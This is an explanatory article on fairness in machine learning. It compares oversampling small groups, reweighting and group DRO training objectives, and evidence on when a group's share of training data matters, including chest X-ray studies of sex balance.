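For the largest set, one pilot would have led the developer to collect about one review from that genre, and another almost 33,000. That set was eight times the size of the pilot, so small errors in the fitted curve could become large when it was extrapolated that far. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as one signal among several. A developer could reasonably also set a minimum number of examples for each group, to guard against implausible recommendations such as collecting a single review. The experiment covers one dataset with two fairly large groups, so it doesn't show how well a pilot would work for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

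### Face recognition after *Gender Shades*

The best-known case of targeted collection comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs and found them least accurate for women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up audit in 2019. As Rolf and colleagues summarise it, companies had responded by collecting more data for the groups with high error rates, and often improved their overall accuracy too.

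This fits the argument that better coverage of a small group can lower the average loss as well as that group's loss. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a company that releases a new version may change the model and the training method along with the data. Both audits also tested products from the late 2010s, so a buyer can't use them to judge how accurate the face recognition systems on sale in 2026 are, either overall or for particular groups.

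### The burden on the people targeted

Oversampling a small group places a greater burden on each of its members. If group A is 10% of the population and supplies 25% of the examples, each member of A is three times as likely to be in the data as a member of group B, the remaining 90%. If A supplies half the examples, each member is nine times as likely. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that targeted collection can subject people to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. This is a particular worry with photographs of faces, which a company can gather without the subjects' knowledge.

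Supporters of oversampling can answer that members of A are also harmed by a model that doesn't work for them. That is a good answer when they will use the model and want it to improve, but a poor one when somebody else will use the model on them, because they may not want a more accurate system then.

The fairness of oversampling also depends on how the collector treats people. In NHANES, participants give informed consent and decide separately whether the survey may keep their blood and urine samples for future studies. The National Center for Health Statistics pays people who attend the examination, helps with transport and childcare if necessary, and sends them their results. A child aged 7 to 17 can refuse the examination even if a parent has agreed. These practices don't remove the extra burden on oversampled groups, but they make the survey much fairer to them than scraping their data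 from the internet would be.

Diminishing returns also give the developer a reason to stop early. In the running case with p = 1, going from 100 to 250 examples of A cuts its removable error from 10 points to 4. The next 250 examples cut it by only 2 more. A developer worried about the burden could stop at 250 and still have most of the benefit. Repeating existing examples would spare people further requests, but it adds no new information about them.

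More data is sometimes the wrong remedy. If annotators consistently mislabel members of A, extra examples labelled the same way will teach the model the same mistakes. A developer who designed the inputs around B may also have left out those that best predict outcomes in A. An allocation based on the scaling law might then give A a very large share of the data, but Rolf and colleagues would prefer a better model or better inputs. They suggest that when a group's best allocation is far above its prevalence, the developer should find out why before asking its members for more data.

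## The view that the training objective should be changed instead of the data

Collecting more examples of a small group costs money and places more demands on its members. On this view, a developer can instead keep the existing data and change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. The simplest change is to give each group a fixed weight. Group DRO adjusts the weights throughout training so that the groups with the highest loss count more.

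### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer scrapes 1,000 examples and only 20 come from group A, which is 10% of the population. A's allocation (α) is 0.02 and its prevalence (γ) is 0.1. To recover the average loss in use, the developer multiplies the loss on each example from A by γ/α, and on each example from B by (1 − γ)/(1 − α). The allocations then cancel:

α × (γ/α) × L_A + (1 − α) × ((1 − γ)/(1 − α)) × L_B = γ × L_A + (1 − γ) × L_B

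This is importance weighting. The weights here are 5 for A and about 0.92 for B. A model that is wrong on 40% of A and 5% of B would make about 8 mistakes on A and 49 on B, an unweighted loss of 5.7%. The weighted count is 8 × 5 + 49 × 0.92, or about 85, which gives the correct loss of 8.5%.

As in a survey, unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Its margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for a simple random sample of 1,000. The scraped data therefore gives about the same precision as a random sample of 490. The method also assumes that the developer knows γ and that the 20 people resemble the rest of A. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if the data has nobody from A.

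A developer can also aim for a mix other than the population's. Replacing both prevalences with ½ makes the two groups count equally. In a dataset with 100 examples of A and 900 of B, each example of A then gets a weight of 5 and each example of B gets 0.56.

Weights can also make training noisier, because models usually learn from small batches of examples. A random batch of 20 from the 100/900 dataset has two examples of A on average, and about one batch in eight has none. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* that weighting the loss gives noisier updates for small groups than drawing more of their examples into each batch. Putting ten examples from each group in every batch would give A the same total weight with steadier updates. In large networks, the effect of weights can also fade as training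 continues.

### The group DRO objective

With fixed weights, the developer has to decide in advance how much each group should count. Group DRO looks for the model that does best under the least favourable weights:

min over θ of max over q of (q_A × L_A(θ) + q_B × L_B(θ))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and q_A and q_B are nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The inner maximum is the model's highest loss over all mixes of the groups.

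Group DRO minimises the highest loss across all possible mixes of the groups. This is always the loss of the worst-served group, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. If a model is wrong for 40% of group A and 5% of group B, an equal mix gives a loss of 22.5%, a mix with 90% from A gives 36.5%, and A alone gives 40%. A model that is wrong for 20% of A and 10% of B is better under this objective, because its highest loss is only 20%.

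One advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know γ. If the worst group's loss is 20%, the average loss in use can't exceed 20% for any mix of groups, as long as the groups themselves don't change.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) proves that some set of fixed weights gives the same result as group DRO when the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the paper gives a small non-convex example in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

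### Two rounds of the algorithm

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues propose alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. It first raises the weights of high-loss groups:

new q_g = q_g × e^(η × L_g) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The constant η sets how quickly the weights change. The algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose a voice assistant has one setting, the length of silence after which it treats a sentence as finished. The best pause is 2 seconds for speakers in group A and 1 second for speakers in group B, and the loss is the squared distance from the best pause. If a tenth of the training data comes from group A, training on average loss would set the pause to 1.1 seconds, with a loss of 0.81 for A and 0.01 for B.

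In this example, group DRO starts from there, with equal weights and η = 1. The weighted loss is lowest at a pause of 1 + q_A seconds, and each model update moves the pause halfway to that value.

1. A's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.81, or 1.12, and B's becomes 0.5 × e^0.01, or 0.51. Dividing by the total gives 0.69 and 0.31. The weighted loss is now lowest at 1.69 seconds, so the pause moves from 1.1 to 1.395 seconds.
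2. The losses are now 0.37 for A and 0.16 for B. The same calculation raises A's weight to 0.73, and the pause moves to 1.56 seconds.

At 1.56 seconds B has the higher loss, 0.32 against 0.19, so B's weight starts to rise. After swinging back and forth, the pause settles at 1.5 seconds, where both losses are 0.25. An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the highest loss each time, which Sagawa and colleagues found less stable. Their version took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

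### Waterbirds

The best-known test of group DRO uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

The table gives accuracy on new images. "Ordinary" means training on average loss.

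| Regularisation | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. The strong penalty, which discourages large parameter values, was 10,000 times the usual size. Early stopping ends training before the model fits every example.

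Group DRO needed this because the network was overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example exactly. With standard settings, both methods reached 100% training accuracy in every group. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritise. A network can reach that accuracy by memorising the 56 difficult images and relying on the background for the rest, but it will then often misclassify new pictures of waterbirds on land.

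Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement without stronger regularisation. This was true of a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even without the stronger regularisation, perhaps because the weights had some effect before the losses reached zero.

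Regularisation didn't help on its own, though. When the strong penalty stopped the network from memorising everything, ordinary training fitted the smallest groups poorly. Its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

Small groups also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, at 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of examples and C is a constant the developer chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

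They also compared group DRO with equal weighting, tuning both. On Waterbirds, equal weighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%, so the simpler method achieved most of the gain. The case for adjusting the weights during training is much stronger on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where equal weighting reached 64.8%, below ordinary training at 66.4%, and group DRO reached 77.7%.

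### Tests and variants since then

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, later tested group DRO with much less data. They used nine image datasets, most with only eight training images in each of the smallest groups. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on eight of the nine, including from 42.1% to 75.6% on slides of breast cancer tissue, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on a set of smiling and unsmiling faces. They applied group DRO to models that had already learned the misleading pattern, which may be harder than using it from the start.

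The most consistently successful method in their study changed the data by generating altered images that exposed the model's mistakes and adding them to the training set with correct labels. Its worst-group accuracy beat group DRO's on six datasets and tied on one. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the labels came from a second model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Still, the result suggests that changing the objective has limited benefit with eight examples.

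Group DRO also needs validation data to choose its settings. Most of the small groups in the study had two validation images, so the validation accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This is a problem because the method depends heavily on the right amount of regularisation. A developer who leaves the training data unchanged may still have to collect more examples of the small group for validation.

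Several recent variants of group DRO address particular weaknesses. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty meant to stop nearly all the weight from going to one group. The task was to classify lung scans, and the training data included only five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma. The model's average score for men and women was 0.815 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.804 for plain group DRO. That difference is too small to rely on, since there were only 155 validation scans and weaker and stronger penalties gave scores between 0.759 and 0.787. In the equations as published, the penalty doesn't affect the weights or the model's updates, so much of the variation may be chance.

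Differential privacy can also make it harder to give small groups more weight in training. It limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person in the training data, usually by capping each example's influence on an update. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues explain that this cap can cancel the extra weight on a small group. Their algorithm instead draws more examples from groups with high loss and adjusts the cap for each group. They report much higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of overall accuracy.

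*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on the assumption that a group's training examples describe the group well by also preparing for shifts within each group. The theory is still limited. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing guarantees cover only convex problems, although developers already use similar methods to choose the mix of text for language models. The paper proves a guarantee for a single artificial neuron, which is far from a whole network.

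### When nobody has recorded the groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Delzer and Bender tried to recover missing labels by clustering images by the features the model relied on, but this gave usable labels for only five of their nine datasets.

Another approach works without group labels. It trains the model to reduce the average loss on the 10% of examples with the highest loss. Any group that makes up at least 10% of the data can't have a higher average loss than this, so keeping it small protects every such group, including groups nobody has thought of.

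*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a smoother version of this idea. Training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 1, which is 25 times as much.

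Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to stop badly served groups from shrinking as users left. In one experiment, people used an autocomplete system to retype tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the African-American English group, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decrease for the Standard American English group.

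The weakness is that an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 99% but the example is mislabelled with the other answer, the loss is about 4.6. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 40% for a correctly labelled member of A, the loss is about 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the mislabelled example counts almost 100 times as much. Training then pushes the model to fit the wrong label or to become less confident about cases it had right.

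Group labels reduce this problem, because a few wrong labels have less effect on a group's average. Without group labels, the method can't tell whether the model serves a person badly or that person's data is mislabelled. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can easily resemble a minority, and they leave open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They also consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples it gives more weight to may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

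### The charge of levelling down

Even when these methods work, improving the worst-served group may not be the right aim. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise fairness methods that "level down", which means making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. In their example, a system misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers. If a gap remains, they could close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, but the system would then miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

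This criticism is of methods that require equal performance, and it is weaker against group DRO. If a model is right for 60% of A and 95% of B, lowering B to 60% closes the gap but leaves worst-group accuracy at 60%, so the group DRO objective neither rewards nor penalises the change. A developer can avoid the worse model by choosing the one with the higher average accuracy whenever two models have the same worst-group accuracy.

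The harder cases are those in which making the system worse for B does help A. In the voice assistant example, moving the pause from 1.1 to 1.5 seconds cuts A's loss from 0.81 to 0.25 and raises B's from 0.01 to 0.25. This isn't levelling down as Mittelstadt and colleagues define it, because no single pause can suit A better without suiting B worse. But the average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The last part of the move, from 1.4 to 1.5 seconds, lowers A's loss by 0.11 and raises B's by 0.09, even though B has nine times as many people.

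Defenders of this view can appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource to distribute in this way. They also cite Rawls's argument that such an arrangement is stable because minorities have reason to go along with it. They accept that the objections to Rawls also apply to their approach, including that it is extremely averse to risk. They mention the alternative of maximising total welfare while giving less weight to improvements for people who are already well served.

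In practice, changing the objective often lowers average accuracy only slightly. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the three tasks and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Most developers would probably accept that trade if the small group's errors were at all serious.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum standard that every group must meet. If the voice assistant's developer decided that no group's loss should exceed 0.36, the best pause would be 1.4 seconds and the average loss would be 0.18. This avoids the part of the trade-off where average loss rises fastest, but someone has to justify the 0.36 limit.

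### Groups that are hard to predict

The worst-served group may be one that no model could serve much better. For example, a model has less information about patients who have had fewer medical tests. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) argue that group DRO can waste effort on such patients. Suppose their loss is 0.31 and could fall only to 0.30, while a second group's loss is 0.20 and could fall to 0.05. Group DRO would favour the first group, although the second could improve far more.

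Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest excess loss, which is the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. They estimate that lowest loss by training separate models on each group, then lower the estimate to allow for uncertainty, by more for smaller groups. On three medical datasets, their full system cut worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. Some of the improvement may come from another part of the system, which shares information between groups that have different tests.

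Excess loss is a sensible guide to where more training would help, but it can hide a disadvantage that someone could fix. If a hospital rarely gives members of group A the most informative test, the group's excess loss may be close to zero even though the model's predictions for them are often wrong. They need the test, because no change to the training objective can supply the information it would provide.

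## The view that a group's share of the data is often not what matters

Oversampling and reweighting both give a small group more influence over training. On this view, a developer should first find out whether that would help the group. Some models perform about equally well on a group whether its members make up all of the training data or none of it. In other cases, a model's errors on a group come from faulty labels or weak measurements, which a larger share of the data wouldn't correct.

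### Eleven mixtures for each pair of groups

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's accuracy on a group depends on that group's allocation. The researchers used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They divided each into two groups in several ways, such as by the patient's sex or by the angle of the X-ray. For each division, they took a model already trained for the task on a random sample and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eleven training sets of equal size. One group's allocation ranged from 0% to 100% across these sets, in steps of 10 percentage points.

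They then fitted a straight line to the results. A slope of 0.10 means that a group's accuracy rises by 10 points as its allocation goes from 0% to 100%. Across the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of the averages for the two groups in each pair when fine-tuning could change the whole network.

| Data | Groups | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.003 |
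| Chest X-rays | Men and women | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal and side views | 0.034 |
| Skin lesions | Men and women | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions | Different sources of images | 0.129 |
| Comments | Before and after 2017 | 0.013 |
| Comments | With and without a mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |

Random divisions gave slopes of up to 0.01 in either direction, so slopes that small are probably noise. The mix of men and women therefore made no clear difference for chest X-rays, but it did for skin lesions. A characteristic that matters in one task may not matter in another.

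The three common explanations of which groups benefit most from a larger share did not consistently predict the slopes. Those groups are supposed to be the ones that were rare in the original training data, the ones the model served worst to begin with, and the ones in which one outcome is much more common than the other. For example, patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data but gained almost nothing from a larger share.

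Two of the explanations did hold in the online comments, though, where initial accuracy and outcome imbalance correlated very strongly with sensitivity to allocation (0.93 and 0.95, ignoring the sign). In the skin-lesion data, the same two correlations were below 0.07. A developer who found that one of these explanations held on one dataset would have little reason to trust it on another.

### Latent separation

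Alloula and colleagues' latent separation hypothesis is that the further apart a model's representations of two groups are, the more its accuracy on those groups depends on their shares of the training data. A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the last layer makes a prediction from that list. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, the last layer can learn much the same thing from either sex, so the ratio of men to women hardly matters. But if frontal and side views of the same disease produce very different lists, the model needs examples of both.

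The handwritten digits are the clearest example. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, which depends on the digit but not on its colour. In the model's representations, digits above 5 and digits below 5 were about twice as far apart as red and green digits. Accuracy on low digits dropped sharply as their share of the data fell, while accuracy on red digits stayed roughly the same whatever their share. Both pairs of groups had equal sizes, outcome rates and initial accuracy, so none of the three common explanations could have predicted the difference.

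The measure of separation is total variation distance, which is the largest gap between two groups in the probability that a representation falls within a given set. The distance is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem about two models that share the same fixed representation but have different last layers, trained on different mixes of the groups:

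change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, and changes in group and overall accuracy are absolute values. Among examples with the same outcome, the total variation distance between the groups is at most ε, so each group's accuracy is within ε of the overall accuracy under either model. Switching models can therefore change a group's accuracy by at most the change in overall accuracy plus 2ε. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 5 percentage points.

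The theorem guarantees that allocation matters little when the distance is small, but not that it matters a lot when the distance is large. The theorem also doesn't cover training that changes the representation itself. A group whose accuracy hardly depends on allocation may still be badly served, because the model could be equally inaccurate for it at every allocation.

Checking the theorem's condition is hard in practice. Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike on every number individually but differ in how the numbers relate to each other, so a low estimate doesn't prove that ε is small.

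In experiments that went beyond the theorem, separation also correlated with sensitivity when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93. Allocation affected loss about ten times as much when they trained from scratch as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. This suggests that a group's share matters more when the model has no earlier training on that group.

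The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is weaker. In one experiment, Alloula and colleagues penalised separation during initial training, which reduced the distance by 13% and the average slope from 0.01 to 0. But the slope was already small, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%.

The hypothesis may be most useful for deciding what data to collect. The researchers tested it on two large chest X-ray models that other teams had trained on over a million images. The most separated groups differed in how the image was taken, such as the view or the type of scanner. Balancing the fine-tuning data on those characteristics raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing it by gender or race did little. Measuring separation costs far less than collecting new data, so it seems worth doing first.

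Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse such results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups. They also point out that their groupings were coarse, so the balance among more specific ethnic groups might still matter even if the balance between white and non-white patients makes no difference.

### Unbalanced mixtures that do as well as balance

Even when the mix does matter, groups may not need equal shares. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of tasks like Waterbirds, whose four groups are waterbirds and landbirds, each on water or on land. In the model, each image has one feature for the bird and one for the background, and each feature follows a normal distribution around one of two opposite values.

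Pan and colleagues considered 343 mixes of the four groups, using seven values for each of three proportions: the share of waterbirds, the share of waterbirds shown on water and the share of landbirds shown on land. For each mix, they calculated which linear classifier would be most accurate on that mix, and how accurate that classifier would be on a test population with 25% from each group.

The balanced mix gave an accuracy of 0.921, and the 90th percentile across the mixes was 0.918, so about a tenth of the mixes came within 0.003 of the balanced mix's accuracy. No mix could do better than the balanced one in this model, because the test population is also balanced, and the best classifier for a population is the one fitted to that population's own mix.

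The model's equations show why a very unequal mix can do as well as balanced data. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of each kind are on water. The four groups then make up 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of the data. The background gives no clue about the bird, so the best classifier ignores it, as it would with balanced data, and its accuracy is again 0.921. In this model, the harm comes from correlations between bird and background and from an unequal ratio of waterbirds to landbirds, not from small groups in themselves.

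However, the model assumes that the developer can find the best classifier for each mix exactly, as if data were unlimited. It therefore leaves out the main reason to worry about small groups, which is that having few examples adds error. Rolf and colleagues' scaling law accounts for this error.

Pan and colleagues' experiments with real networks do include it, at least for moderately small groups. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, a balanced mix gave an average group accuracy of 0.953, and the top tenth of mixes gave 0.959 to 0.966. The best scores from 343 single runs are bound to be partly lucky, but top mixes still averaged between 0.954 and 0.965 when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds. No group's share fell below about 1.6%, or roughly 140 of 9,000 images, so the results don't show that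 a mix with only ten examples of a group would do as well.

They also used the model to calculate which direction of change to an existing mix would raise accuracy fastest, and compared this with moving towards balance. They tested three starting mixes on each of four datasets, and the calculated direction gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons. On the first Waterbirds mix, it reached 84.2%, against 79.7% for moving towards balance. They had chosen starting mixes for which the two directions differed a lot, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

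### When balancing fails

If correlations cause the harm, removing them should help. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when removing them is enough. They studied joint balancing, which resamples or reweights the data until the outcome and another factor, such as the background, are statistically independent. The groups don't have to be the same size, and the 45/45/5/5 mix of birds already meets this condition.

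They describe each task with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Two conditions together guarantee that joint balancing works. In the bird example, they are:

1. Once the background is known, the parts of the image that depend on it carry no further information about the bird.
2. Once the kind of bird is known, the features that identify it don't vary with the background.

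Balancing can still work when these conditions fail, but it isn't guaranteed to. The model also has to learn a representation that keeps the bird's features separate from the background.

Schrouff and colleagues tested several cases by adding coloured noise to images of handwritten digits. The model had to classify each digit as smaller or larger than 5, and the colour was correlated with the correct answer.

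| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour correlated with the answer, no balancing | 38.0% |
| The same task after joint balancing | 83.6% |
| Balanced on one factor, but a green cross is also a clue | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but colour depends on both the answer and another factor | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when colour was the only misleading clue. With the green cross, the model could still rely on a clue that nobody had balanced. In the last case, the answer had helped to determine the colour, so the colour still carried information about the answer after balancing. The model relied on the colour and got every example in one group wrong when that link was absent from the test data.

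The direction of cause and effect also matters. A bird's species determines how it looks, but the text of a product review influences whether readers find it helpful. In tasks like the review example, the second condition usually fails. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, joint balancing made its accuracy more stable but lost useful information. Leaving the data unbalanced and adding a penalty to training worked better.

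In the blond-hair task that Sagawa and colleagues had also used, about half of the women in the photographs had blond hair, but only 7% of the men did. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. After further tests, the researchers suspected that another factor was influencing the results, so a developer who has balanced one factor should still check each group's accuracy.

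### Faulty labels and weaker measurements

Some errors have nothing to do with the mix of groups in the data. Suppose a disease affects 10% of women, but their medical records miss one case in five. A model trained on these records will learn a rate of about 8%, and ten times as many records will only bring it closer to 8%. If the test records have the same fault, testing won't reveal the error.

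A measurement can also be less informative for one group. Doctors use the protein troponin to detect heart attacks, but the usual criteria miss one in five heart attacks in women, according to research cited in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024). *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (Straw and Wu, 2022) cites a similar finding that albumin, a protein made by the liver, predicts mortality better in men than in women. More data on women would help if the problem is that doctors use the same threshold for both sexes, because a model could learn a separate one for women. It would help much less if the protein carries less information about women's health.

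Images from one group can also be harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast tissue, which can hide parts of the lungs on an X-ray and causes difficulty for radiologists as well as models. The paper distinguishes performance gaps caused by imbalanced data from those caused by such differences in the images or by label errors.

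A model can also learn to recognise a treatment instead of a disease. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, and on those who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Patients without a drain may not have been treated yet, so a missed diagnosis could matter most for them. Including equal numbers of men and women wouldn't fix this, because the drain would still be a misleading clue.

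### Chest X-rays of men and women

Medical studies of sex balance in training data can seem to contradict each other. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They matched the number of cases of each disease between the men's and women's images, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Models trained only on men were worse at ranking women with a disease above women without it, and models trained only on women did worse on men. They found the same pattern in a second dataset, CheXpert, and with two other kinds of network.

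Results for each sex were also significantly worse when it made up 25% of the training data than when it made up 50%. But raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant improvement. This fits the idea of coverage, since each sex needed enough examples but gained little from making up more than half of the data.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two datasets to train models on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% from women. Alloula and colleagues cite the study for cases in which results for women stayed the same or got worse as the share of women rose. But Weng and colleagues found that representation did influence performance, strongly for some diseases, though it didn't fully explain the gaps between men and women.

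In the NIH data, models were better at detecting pneumothorax in men even when trained only on images of women. In CheXpert the gap was reversed. If anatomy were the main cause, the gap should have favoured the same sex in both datasets. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. When they trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. The cause therefore seems to lie partly in the NIH test data.

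Label errors are one possible cause. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and earlier work had found that such software could record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the patient was still ill. Some patients had as many as 184 images. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, choosing one labelled with the disease if there was one. This gave considerably better results than choosing an image at random, which suggests that many of the "no finding" labels were wrong.

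The two studies mostly answer different questions. Larrazabal and colleagues found that models usually perform worse on a sex that is missing or scarce in the training data. Weng and colleagues also tested whether training on equal numbers of each sex makes performance equal, and often it didn't.

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, found no clear effect of sex in models that recognise COVID-19. They tried eleven ratios of men to women, each with 1,400 images, and average accuracy was always between 97.0% and 98.9%. But they reported accuracy for all patients together, so a gain for men could have hidden a loss for women. They also varied the ratio only among the COVID-19 patients.

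A further problem is that all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a separate American dataset, so a model could score highly for patients of either sex by recognising the source of an image. The study did find that models trained on one age range were less accurate for patients further from that range, although the differences were modest and the number of training images also varied between age ranges.

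The table compares the designs of the four chest X-ray studies.

| Study | Images | Earlier training | Results by sex? | Effect of the sex mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larrazabal and colleagues | 48,568 (NIH) or 27,147 (CheXpert) per split | Everyday photographs | Yes | Worse for the missing sex |
| Weng and colleagues | One per patient | Pretrained network | Yes | Depends on the disease |
| Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | 1,400 per experiment | Everyday photographs | No | None clear |
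| Alloula and colleagues | 22,353 for fine-tuning | Chest X-rays of both sexes | Yes | Close to zero |

Earlier training probably explains much of the difference between the first and last rows. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a network trained on everyday photographs, so when they trained it only on men's X-rays, none of its training data included X-rays of women. Alloula and colleagues started with a model already trained on X-rays of both sexes, even when their fine-tuning data included no women. The diseases and datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training. But a developer whose starting model was trained on many X-rays of women has less reason to worry about women's share of the fine-tuning data than one whose starting model was trained on none.

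### Small heart and liver datasets

Straw and colleagues tested sex balancing on two small heart-disease datasets, using models that combine many decision trees. In the first, with 299 heart-failure patients, balancing lowered average accuracy from 84.2% to 76.0%. In the second, a coronary artery disease dataset with about 750 patients, it raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7%.

The researchers balanced the data by adding artificial records of women, generated with SMOTE, so neither result shows what data from more real women would do. The comparison also seems to use different test patients before and after balancing. The balanced heart-failure training set had 272 records, which is 70% of 388 (194 men and 194 women). There were only 105 real women, so the researchers appear to have added the artificial records before setting aside the test data.

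Accuracy for men in the heart-failure data fell from 84.8% to 73.6% after balancing, but the artificial records of women may not have caused the drop. A model trained on 136 men and no women was only 72.4% accurate for men, although the original training data had about the same number of men. Something else probably differed between the original model and the later ones, or the dataset was too small to give dependable results.

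Straw and Wu did a similar study of liver disease with 583 patients, of whom 142 were women. Balancing raised overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points for all four types of model they tested, but three of the four still missed a larger share of cases in women than in men. For logistic regression, the gap grew from 24 to 29 points.

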